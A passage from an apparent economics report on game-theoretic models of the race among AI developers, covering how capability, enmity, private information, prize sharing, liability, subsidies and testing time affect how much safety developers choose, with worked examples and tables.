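Polborn's model does not apply directly to this question because it assumes that all developers are equally capable and know each other's valuations. A developer's strength depends only on how few restrictions it chooses, so no developer has a lead it could give up for more safety.

But the same rule can be added to the basic race with two developers and private capabilities. Suppose that total safety is the lower of the two safety levels. There is then an equilibrium in which every developer, whatever its capability, chooses the same level:

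s = μ(1 − e)/e, up to a maximum of 1.

As in Polborn's model, lower levels are also equilibria, but this is the safest one (the text's own calculation). A strong developer that was more careful than its rival would only make itself more likely to lose, because the rival's lower level would still set the risk.

The weakest possible developer limits the common level of precautions. It is certain to lose the race if it matches everyone else's precautions, so it has the least to lose from a disaster and the strongest reason to cut its own. If μ is 1, all developers can take full precautions at an enmity of 0.5, but the highest possible common level falls to 0.33 at 0.75, to 0.11 at 0.9 and to 0 at 1.

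*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the more advanced of two firms sets the risk for both. A firm that is behind adds no danger until it overtakes. The leader's restraint then protects everyone, whereas under the least-careful rule it achieves nothing unless the weakest developer matches it.

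## What if capability makes safety cheaper or winning more valuable?

In the basic model, full safety lowers every developer's performance by one unit, a loss that a strong developer can accept more easily than a weak one. If the loss instead grows in proportion to capability, this advantage disappears. All developers then choose the same safety level if capabilities are evenly spread, but a modest change in that distribution can make the strongest developer the least careful. A prize that grows with capability also makes strong developers less careful, except when enmity is 1.

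### When safety takes a share of capability

A fixed cost suits precautions that take every developer the same time, such as a six-month series of tests. Other precautions scale with the developer's size. For example, a rule that reserved a fifth of each laboratory's computing power for safety would take much more from a large laboratory than from a small one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models safety this second way. Its labs divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with 5 percent going to safety at full speed.

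Suppose that a safety level of s takes a share s of a developer's capability. Performance is then

k = x(1 − s).

At a safety level of 0.6, a developer with capability 1 has a performance of 0.4, and one with capability 2 has 0.8. A small cut ε in safety now raises performance by xε, so a strong developer gains more speed from it than a weak one. Setting the gain equal to the cost, with capabilities evenly spread, gives

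s = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1),

whatever the developer's capability (the text's own calculation, like the other results on this variant).

With two developers and an enmity of 1, every developer chooses a safety level of 0.5. Suppose μ is 1 and a developer with capability 0.9 cuts its safety level by 0.01. Its performance rises by 0.009, which takes it past rivals who are up to 0.018 more capable. It gains 0.018 × 0.5 = 0.009 and loses 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For a developer with capability 0.3, the gain and the loss are both 0.003. The stronger developer loses three times as much because it wins three times as often, but it also gains three times as much because the cut raises its performance by three times as much.

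Unlike in the basic model, maximum capability doesn't affect the risk of disaster, because doubling everyone's capability doubles everyone's performance and leaves the ranking unchanged. The risk is e(n − 1)/(e(n − 1) + 1), so at an enmity of 1 it is 50 percent with two developers and 80 percent with five. An extra developer always makes the race more dangerous, whereas in the basic model it can make the race safer when μ is high. The risk also approaches 0 as enmity does, instead of staying at one in three.

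Both versions assume that half of full safety costs half as much as full safety. In practice, returns to safety investment may diminish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. In its calibration, putting 25 percent of every lab's computing power into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent.

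### The price of safety

The fixed cost and the proportional cost are special cases of a more general race, where full safety costs a developer with capability x an amount c(x):

k = x − c(x) × s.

Developers' performance does not depend on c(x), the capability given up per unit of safety. Each developer gives up the same amount of capability as in the basic model, and c(x) determines how much safety results. The safety level is therefore the basic model's formula divided by c(x), as long as this never exceeds 1. The table covers four choices of c(x) for two developers with e = μ = 1 (the text's own calculation).

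| Capability | Performance | Price falls with capability, c = 1 − x/2 | Fixed price, c = 1 | Proportional price, c = x | Price rises faster than capability, c = x(0.5 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The price of safety might fall with capability if a strong developer can use its own AI systems for safety research. It might rise faster than capability if more powerful systems can fail in more ways or are harder to test. When capabilities are evenly spread, stronger developers choose more safety only if the price rises less than in proportion to capability.

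An observer who saw only performance could not tell the four races apart. A regulator that wants to know whether the leader is the careful competitor therefore has to find out how much safety costs the leader.

### When strong developers are common

With a proportional price, the even spread is exactly the case where capability makes no difference, so a small change in the distribution decides which developer is more careful. For any distribution, the safety level is the general formula from the basic model divided by x. Suppose that there are two developers, that enmity is 1, and that capability runs from 0 to 1 with

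F(x) = (exp(x) − 1)/(exp(1) − 1).

Capabilities near 1 are then about 2.7 times as common as capabilities near 0, and the safety level is

s(x) = 1/x − 1/(exp(x) − 1).

It falls from 0.50 for the weakest developer to 0.42 for the strongest. The next table compares this with an even spread of capability and with F(x) = x(2 − x), where strong developers are rare (calculated for this report).

| Capability | Strong developers rare | Even spread | Strong developers common |
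|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

All three distributions are log-concave, which is enough to keep safety from falling with capability when the price is fixed. The condition is stricter when the price is proportional. It depends on the percentage by which the number of weaker rivals would grow if a developer's capability were 1 percent higher. With an even spread, that increase is 1 percent at every level of capability. If strong developers are common, it rises from 1 percent at the bottom of the range to 1.6 percent at the top, so the strongest developers have the most to gain from cutting safety.

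This reversal is milder than the one in a crowded leading group, but it can occur without a gap in the range of capabilities or a cluster of competitors with nearly equal capability.

### A prize that grows with capability

In the basic model, a safe win is worth 1 to every developer. But a strong developer may earn more from winning, for example because it has enough chips to serve the whole market. Suppose a safe win is worth v(x) to a developer with capability x, while a rival's safe win is still worth 1 − e.

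When enmity is 1, the size of the prize doesn't change the best safety level. A developer gets nothing when it loses, so a prize ten times as large multiplies by ten both the gain from overtaking a rival and the loss from a disaster after a win.

When enmity is lower, losing has some value, and that value does not grow with the prize. Suppose a developer with capability 0.9 faces one rival, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1. In the basic model, its safety level is 0.6, and cutting safety by 0.01 lets it beat rivals up to 0.03 more capable than those it already beats. Winning is worth 0.6 and losing 0.3, so the gain from the cut, 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009, equals the loss, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If the prize doubles, winning is worth 1.2 and losing is still worth 0.3. The gain triples to 0.027 and the loss doubles to 0.018, so the developer now wants to cut its safety.

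The developer behaves as if its enmity were

1 − (1 − e)/v(x).

A prize of 2 raises an enmity of 0.5 to 0.75, and an enormous prize raises any enmity to almost 1. If the prize in the same race is v(x) = 1 + x, the safety level of a developer with capability 0.5 falls only from 0.33 to 0.31, but that of the strongest developer falls from 0.67 to 0.59 (the text's own calculation).

With two developers and an even spread of capability, the stronger one still chooses more safety, because enmity cannot exceed 1 and safety increases with capability even at that level. With more developers, a prize that rises sharply with capability can lead a stronger developer to choose less safety than a weaker one. Suppose there are five developers with an enmity of 0.1, and a safe win is worth 10 to those with a capability above 0.5 and 1 to the rest. The safety level reaches 0.36 at a capability of 0.5, falls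 to 0.22 at 0.8 and is only 0.24 at the top of the range (the text's own calculation).

These results depend on what happens to the losers. If a larger prize makes a rival's safe win proportionally more valuable to them, it has no effect at any level of enmity. If a disaster does more harm than the loss of the prize, as in Polborn's (2025) model, a larger prize encourages risk even when a rival's safe win is worth nothing to the losers.

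### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause has the opposite effect, because giving away part of the prize lowers enmity. Bova and colleagues also ask whether developers would agree to such a clause.

Signing the clause makes a safe win worth less to the winner. If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize and regards these donations as d times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies the value of its safe win by 1 − τd. But the clause also makes the race safer, which benefits developers.

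Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5 and A leads B by 0.2. Without a clause, A's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. If d is 0.4, a pledge of 71 percent is just enough to make A choose full safety. A's payoff then rises to 0.71 and B's to 0.57 (calculated here from Bova and colleagues' formulas). A gives up more than two thirds of the prize but is still better off, because without the clause it had a 60 percent chance of getting nothing.

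In general, a clause that guarantees full safety benefits a leader with safety level s if d is at most 1/(1 + s), so a leader that would be less careful without the clause is more willing to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if everyone signs, so that developers can't leave the cost to others.

These results are for public capabilities, where a low enough enmity makes any leader with a positive lead choose full safety. With private information, enmity falls in the same way, but some risk remains in the basic model. With two developers and μ = 2, the risk approaches 8 percent rather than 0 as the pledge approaches the whole prize, unless luck matters or losers can also cause disasters.

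Bova and colleagues do not analyse a voluntary clause when each developer knows its own capability, because signing would then reveal something about the developer. A developer strong enough to be sure of a safe win would gain nothing from the clause and would refuse to sign, and its rivals could infer that it was strong.

A penalty for causing a disaster could complement prize sharing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. It argues that prize sharing and private liability address this problem from opposite sides, and that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

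Liability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster in the basic race with private capabilities. Suppose there are two developers, e = μ = 1, and a winner that causes a disaster must pay a penalty as large as the prize. Every safety level then rises by 0.5, and the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 17 percent (the text's own calculation). This assumes that the developer expects to pay. A company that has lost everything can't pay, so liability would probably need insurance or a deposit in advance.

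### Buying safety with computing power

The races so far start with a given capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is

k = B × X_k^β,

where X_k is the computing power that a developer spends on performance, B is its productivity and β determines how fast performance grows with computing power. The odds that its system is safe are

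odds = A × X_s^α × k^(−θ),

where X_s is the computing power that it spends on safety, and A and α play the same roles as B and β. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a safety level of 0.8. A developer wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance, so luck always plays a part.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 0.5 percent. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative when only safe products sell, and they give self-driving cars as an example.

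Doubling spending on both safety and capability multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. The odds don't change when θ equals α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ exceeds α/β.

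The same line, θ = α/β, separates the prices of safety in the basic race. To raise performance by 1 percent without becoming less safe, a developer needs θ/α percent more computing power for safety and 1/β percent more for performance. If θ = α/β, the two grow at the same rate and safety takes a constant share of the budget. When θ is higher, safety takes a growing share, as it does when its price rises faster than capability (the text's own comparison).

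Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, as does safety on some benchmarks, but they note that there is far less research on safety. Researchers can therefore use their formulas to identify what to measure, but not to settle whether cheaper chips make the race safer.

### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues then let a government or a cloud company charge developers different prices. They find that a large enough subsidy for one developer can make the risk of disaster as small as desired, provided that developers lose something if a disaster happens. The subsidized developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so it no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

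A small subsidy to the trailing developer can reduce safety, because it may only make the race closer. In the public-information version of the basic model, suppose that enmity is 1 and A leads B by 0.4, so A's safety level is 0.4. If a sponsor adds 0.3 to B's capability, A's lead and safety level both fall to 0.1. B would need a subsidy of 0.8 to lead by 0.4 and restore the original safety level, and 1.4 to reach full safety. A would need only 0.6 to reach full safety (the text's own calculation).

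In Jensen and colleagues' model, though, helping the stronger developer is not always best. They compare two developers that differ only in B, their productivity at turning computing power into performance, and give one of them a moderate subsidy. The better choice depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster:

| Who can cause a disaster | Low θ | High θ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | Stronger developer, if θ is above −1 | Stronger developer |
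| Either developer | Weaker developer | Stronger developer |

When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidizing the stronger one relieves some of the competitive pressure on it, while the weaker one would cut corners with or without help. When θ is low, both are willing to be safe, but a larger gap between them would push the weaker one to cut corners. Its corner-cutting matters more if it can cause a disaster without winning. In the example Jensen and colleagues plot, where the stronger developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing power, giving no subsidy is safer than any of the subsidies at high values of θ.

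Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Subsidising the cautious developer leads the reckless one to sacrifice safety to keep up. Subsidising the reckless developer reduces its need to take risks, and the cautious one will not sacrifice much safety in response. For many parameter values, it is therefore safer to subsidise the reckless developer. The result is clearer when developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is safer to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard.

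Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters and keeping the claims that held in every case they tried, but they did not prove them. They also assume that the prize is fixed. If developers value performance for itself, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner, even a huge subsidy may not bring the risk close to 0.

Capabilities are public in this model, since every developer knows its rivals' productivity, prices and beliefs. The result about a very large advantage also holds when capabilities are private, but the advantage has to be larger. In the basic race with two developers and e = μ = 1, a subsidy that added 1 to A's capability would make A choose full safety if everyone knew that the two were equally capable. If capabilities are private, the subsidy has to add 2 to rule out a disaster, because A might have the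 lowest possible capability and B the highest.

A secret subsidy would need to be only 1.5, because B would still follow its ordinary rule and its performance would never exceed 0.5. If B knew about the subsidy, it would cut its precautions to compete (the text's own calculation). However, a large government contract would be difficult to hide, and the saving from secrecy disappears if losers can also cause disasters.

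### When extra resources backfire

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. It finds that a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but that the firms race even when it is negative.

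A firm may race for something it expects to be bad because its rivals' success would be worse. In an explanation of the paper published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda points out that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A similar threshold appears in the race with private capabilities if safety takes a share of capability. Suppose a safe win is worth 10, a rival's safe win or no race at all is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −30 to every developer. Relative to a disaster, a safe win is worth 40 and a rival's safe win 30, so enmity is 0.25. The table gives the expected value of each outcome (the text's own calculation).

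| Developers | Safety level | Value if the developer wins | Value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −3.3 | −10.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −10.0 | −15.0 |

With three or more developers, even the winner is worse off than if nobody had built the technology. But losing to a rival would be worse still, so no developer stops. With only two developers, each has an expected payoff of −2 and would still prefer that the race had never begun.

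In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the risk of doom, given that a firm achieves AGI, changes sign at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. A likely reason is that in markets below the critical size, firms value their own success enough to protect it. Above that size, the main benefit of winning is keeping a rival from winning, and speed does that better than safety.

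Limits on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous and a race between many firms safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public AI project can help in some conditions, and UChicago Harris explains that it could lead private firms to be more careful. A single firm may also gain from a credible promise to go more slowly, since its rivals should then slow down as well. In the calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

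Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not list hidden capability among the ingredients of their model, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe as Armstrong and colleagues' static race with market structure added. There can still be a critical market size under private information, as the example with enmity 0.25 shows. In the basic race, however, the effect of capability does not change sign with the number of developers. Doubling every developer's capability always makes the race safer if safety takes a fixed amount of capability, and has no effect if safety takes a share of it. In Jensen and colleagues' model with identical developers, the effect depends on θ. The case for restricting or subsidising computing power across a whole industry therefore depends on how extra resources turn into safety, which cannot be determined from any of these models.

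## Does the answer change when the race unfolds over time?

When a race unfolds over time, a developer that knows it is ahead can still use its lead to improve safety by testing for longer. A developer that doesn't know it is ahead may test no longer than anyone else. A weaker developer can also release nothing and wait, which the single-move race doesn't allow.

The single-move race also leaves out that developers learn as they go and can catch up when they are behind. Each developer decides when to release its system as well as how carefully to build it, and rivals can draw conclusions about its strength from each month that it releases nothing.

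### Testing in secret

Suppose a developer has a working system and is testing it. After m months of testing, its safety level is 1 − exp(−m/6), which is 0.63 after six months and 0.86 after twelve. Enmity is 1, so the developer gets nothing if a rival releases first, and the chance of that is h in any month. The developer should release when another month of testing would add only as much safety as it puts at risk, which gives

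s = 1/(1 + 6h).

If h is 5 percent, the developer tests for 8.8 months and reaches a safety level of 0.77. Another month would raise that level by about 0.04, but it would also bring a 5 percent chance of losing a release worth 0.77, an expected loss of about 0.04. The table shows how fear of being overtaken shortens testing. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

| Chance that the rival releases in a month | Months of testing | Safety level |
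|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.4 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.45 |

The rival works in secret, so the developer has to estimate h. Suppose each developer's chance of completing a working system is the same every month, however long it has been trying, and that it then tests for a fixed time. Once the race is well under way, the rival's monthly chance of releasing a system equals its monthly chance of completing one. A developer that finished early therefore faces the same h as one that finished late. The early developer is more likely to win, but it doesn't test for longer because it cannot tell that it is ahead.

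The result changes if systems become easier to build as the race goes on. A developer that finishes early then faces a lower h and tests for longer, so the stronger developer is again the safer one. If systems become harder to build, a developer that finishes early tests less.

A developer that everyone knows is faster takes more care. If developer A has a 5 percent chance of completing a system each month and developer B has a 2 percent chance, A's safety level is 0.89 and B's is 0.77. The same is true in the single-move race with a known favourite.

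Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model patent races in which each firm secretly improves an innovation until it decides to patent it. If firms could watch each other, each would want to patent just before its rival was ready, the rival would respond by moving earlier, and the waiting time would keep shrinking. Secrecy stops this because a firm cannot tell whether its rival is ready. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows disclosure, and that firms may patent smaller advances when their results are more likely to leak. Another version of *Preemption Games with Private Information* notes that waiting has a drawback because firms duplicate each other's work, mostly early in the race.

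The same thing happens in the testing example if both developers can see when a system is complete. Once B completes its system, A has to release its own, because B would otherwise release one that is almost untested. A therefore tests for exactly as long as its lead, much as safety depends on the lead in the single-move race with public capabilities. Two developers that finish together do no testing, whereas each would test for 8.8 months at h = 5 percent if completion were secret.

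But when progress is public, a developer with a long lead can keep testing. Secrecy therefore leads to more testing in close races but less in lopsided ones. At h = 5 percent, these effects cancel out, and the average safety level is 0.77 whether progress is secret or public.

### What a rival's silence means

A developer that hears nothing from a rival may conclude that there isn't one. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival exists, and that an active rival would have a 5 percent chance of releasing each month. After two years of silence, the chance that a rival exists has fallen to 23 percent, and the safety level at which the developer should release rises from 0.87 to 0.94 (this report's calculation).

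Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, analyse a race whose two competitors enter at random, secret times. Neither knows that the other has entered until one of them moves, which ends the race. They find that competitive pressure both rises and falls over time, probably because a rival is at first unlikely to have entered, then more likely to be close to moving, until a long time without a move suggests that it will not move at all. Bobtcheff and Mariotti also find that private information tends to reduce the value that competitors destroy by moving too early.

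A rival's silence can also be bad news about the technology. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, consider two players who receive separate evidence about the same risky project. If one is about to invest first, the other has held back, perhaps because its own evidence was discouraging. Economists call this a winner's curse, since the first player to invest may be the one whose evidence is most misleadingly good. Players allow for this by gathering more evidence before they invest.

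Firms seem to draw this kind of conclusion. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study of drug companies by Krieger (2021), who found that a company was more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology left the race, even though it had less reason to fear being overtaken. For AI, a rival's delay might similarly mean that the rival has found a safety problem that others share.

Secret learning can also lead rivals to learn less. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players can pay to study a risky action before taking it, and neither sees what the other has done. One player's study can encourage or discourage the other's, depending on what the players believed at the start.

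### When a laggard gambles

Unlike these timing models, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes a disaster that harms everybody. In its model, two developers each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may advance by one level each period. In every period, a developer can wait or deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a developer's most capable version is the one it understands least. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Enmity means the same as in the basic model, and the developers always know each other's level.

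Below level 3, a developer gains from deploying if

expected loss from waiting × chance that the attempt ends the race > chance that the attempt causes a disaster.

The expected losses here are this report's own derivation from the model, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. A developer that is sure to lose the race has an expected loss equal to enmity, e. If two developers are at the same level and both intend to wait, each has an expected loss of only e/2, because each will win half the time. The laggard therefore has more to gain from deploying, but it also understands any given version less well, so deploying is more dangerous.

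Suppose the laggard's only version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 percent chance of winning each time it is deployed. A developer at level 2 can deploy an equally capable version with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of winning. The table shows the overall risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium, calculated for this report using one of Stafford and colleagues' examples for the remaining values.

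| Enmity | What the laggard does | Disaster risk with one developer behind | Disaster risk with both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.7, the laggard's expected loss from waiting is 0.70. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance that an attempt ends the race gives 0.098. That is less than the 0.11 chance of disaster, so the laggard waits. At an enmity of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.88 and the product is 0.124, which is above 0.11, so the laggard deploys, even though it is more than three times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

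Stafford and colleagues prove a general version for certain ranges of risk and for progress that is either slow or fast. Their result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race. When this product is high, the race is more dangerous with one developer behind than with the developers level. When it is lower, the reverse is true, and when it is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe. A developer too far behind to have a real chance therefore waits, while one that is closer may gamble.

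The stronger developer is clearly the safer one when the weaker one gambles. At an enmity of 0.7, however, the weaker developer takes no risk while it is behind, because it doesn't deploy. Any disaster in that period therefore comes from the stronger developer, even though each of its attempts is fairly safe.

The leader may also take more risk if it expects the laggard to gamble, because it can end the race first by deploying early. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues still find the same overall pattern in that case.

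They also find that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one developer is behind. If deploying the most capable version has a 22 percent chance of disaster, neither developer deploys at first, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If safety research lowers that chance to 16 percent, both deploy their most capable versions immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent (calculated here from their model). Further safety improvements then lower the overall risk, because the developers have no more precautions to abandon.

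Stafford and colleagues suggest that third parties could make a race with a reckless laggard safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead. They warn against treating this as a general rule, because helping a laggard with no hope of winning could bring it just close enough to gamble, and reducing enmity may work better.

### When the leader slows down

In Stafford and colleagues' model, developers choose when to deploy but not how fast they learn. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where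 α is larger than β.

Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold. If this danger is a constant rate λ, there are two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and two firms level with the threshold cannot keep to its pace indefinitely.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
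- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for λ are 0.5 and 1. The lower one comes from weighing the danger against what a firm gains when both firms grow faster, and the upper one from weighing it against what a firm gains by growing faster while its rival's speed stays the same. When λ is between the two, each firm would rather that both slowed down, but racing is still its best choice if it expects its rival always to race.

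In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind goes at full speed, and the leader may pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. The leader is then the more restrained firm, because only it can cross the threshold into danger. But if technology is already too far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest models for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.09 time units if λ is 0.6, and up to 0.61 if λ is 0.9 (the text's own calculation). One time unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If λ is above 1, pacing survives any delay.

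Outside evaluators who report on models before deployment could shorten this delay. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as an example. However, both firms in this version start with the same known capability, and each later discovers what the other did. Recent progress is therefore hidden only for a while, unlike in a race where a firm never knows how strong its rival is.

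### Waiting for somebody else to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two equally capable firms over two periods. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a system shows everyone whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. The two systems' risks are correlated because AI firms build on similar methods. The first firm to release a safe system keeps a larger share of the market.

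Suppose that each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, that tests would catch every problem, and that both systems are safe with a probability of 72 percent. A firm that releases first and alone keeps 70 percent of the market if its rival enters later, instead of 50 percent. The value of going first is then 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. A safe release earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs L, so releasing untested is worth 0.8 − 0.2L in the first period. Both firms would earn more by waiting whenever this is negative, but they do not always wait (calculated here from Choi and colleagues' conditions):

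| Cost of an unsafe release, L | First-period value of an untested release | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.10 | Both release untested |
| 5 | −0.20 | Both release untested or both wait |
| 6 | −0.40 | Both wait |

When L is 5, a firm releases only if it expects its rival to release too. If both release, they split the market, which halves each firm's expected loss, whereas a firm that waits gives its rival the early advantage. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

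If tests are unreliable and the two systems are similar, a firm may instead wait to learn from its rival's release. Suppose that tests catch only half of unsafe systems and that the correlation between the risks is 0.5. A clean test lowers the chance that a firm's system is unsafe from 20 to 11 percent. That chance falls to 5 percent if the rival has released a system that proved safe, but rises to 43 percent if the rival's system proved unsafe (the text's own calculation). Both firms may then wait for the other to release first, even when they would earn more if both released.

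Private information matters in this model, but it is about test results, not capability. Neither firm is more capable than the other, so the model cannot show whether a more capable firm would wait longer.

### Does a larger disaster slow the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of a disaster has no effect on when competitors deploy, if it harms them all equally. It models deployment as an investment that two players can delay, where the winner takes nearly everything. Player A faces the same risk of disaster whether it deploys or B does. The loss therefore cancels out when A compares the two outcomes, and A deploys as if the risk did not exist. The argument relies on the loss being shared, not on any difference in capability.

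But the harm from a disaster cancels out only if both systems are equally dangerous. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −10 to both players. A's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and B's has a 30 percent chance. A expects −1.2 if it deploys first and −3 if B does, so it wants to go first. B expects −2.3 if it deploys first and −2 if A does, so it would rather let A win (this report's own calculation). A larger disaster would make B even more willing to give way. However, B has to know that A's system is safer, and it can't know this when the risk of each system is private information.

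The same model's result differs from that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes the difference to timing, because the players in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model choose before the race begins. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do slow down during a race if the danger is high enough, partly because a leader that pauses avoids the danger rather than passing it to its rival.

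*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the pace of a race between identical labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of computing power for capability research, and arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. With three labs, each accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule for all labs, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. The racing labs therefore get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under the common rule. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

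Going slower helps in that model only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that learning, extra months would expose everyone to danger for longer. Labs in the model would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with Hopenhayn and Squintani's warning about leaks, because a rival learns from a leak that it may be overtaken, whereas complete sharing removes the lead.

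The labs in this model have no private capabilities and cannot change their research shares when a rival pulls ahead. The paper lists several things that could change its results, including leads that labs can see and strategies that respond to those leads.

### Inferring capability from delay

The result that stronger developers are safer is strongest when everybody knows who is ahead. It is weaker when the developer that is behind prefers to wait, since the leader may then be the only one taking risks. If capability is private, the result depends on what a developer can infer about its rival, and none of the models above fully solves that problem. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, competitors can hide their progress, but there is no shared disaster. In the models with a shared disaster, capabilities are public or hidden only for a fixed time, or the competitors are treated as equals.

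The missing step is to work out what to infer from a rival's delay when the rival's capability affects both how soon it could release and how carefully it tests. Suppose that B is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong B always tests for twelve months, while a weak B skimps on testing and has a 10 percent chance of releasing each month, then six months without a release raises the chance that B is strong to 65 percent. If instead a strong B has a 10 percent chance of releasing each month and a weak B has nothing to release, the same delay lowers that chance to 35 percent (both figures are this report's own calculations).

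In both cases, B has about a 3.5 percent chance of releasing in the next month. But if strong developers test for a year, A should expect a 78 percent chance of a release at the end of month twelve and plan to finish before then. If weak developers have nothing to release, the danger keeps falling and A can test for longer.

The example assumes B's behavior, which a solved model would have to derive. B's testing time would depend on what A infers from B's silence, and vice versa. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that this kind of updating looks intractable at first, even in a patent race where nobody chooses a safety level.

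## Do people, AI models and AI companies behave as the theory predicts?

Their behavior matches the theory only in part. In auction experiments that closely match the basic race, people with more capability choose more safety, but often less than the theory predicts. People and language models have also played games framed as AI races, but no player's capability is hidden in those games, so they test other parts of the theory. AI companies are the hardest to compare with the theory, because outsiders cannot observe their safety levels.

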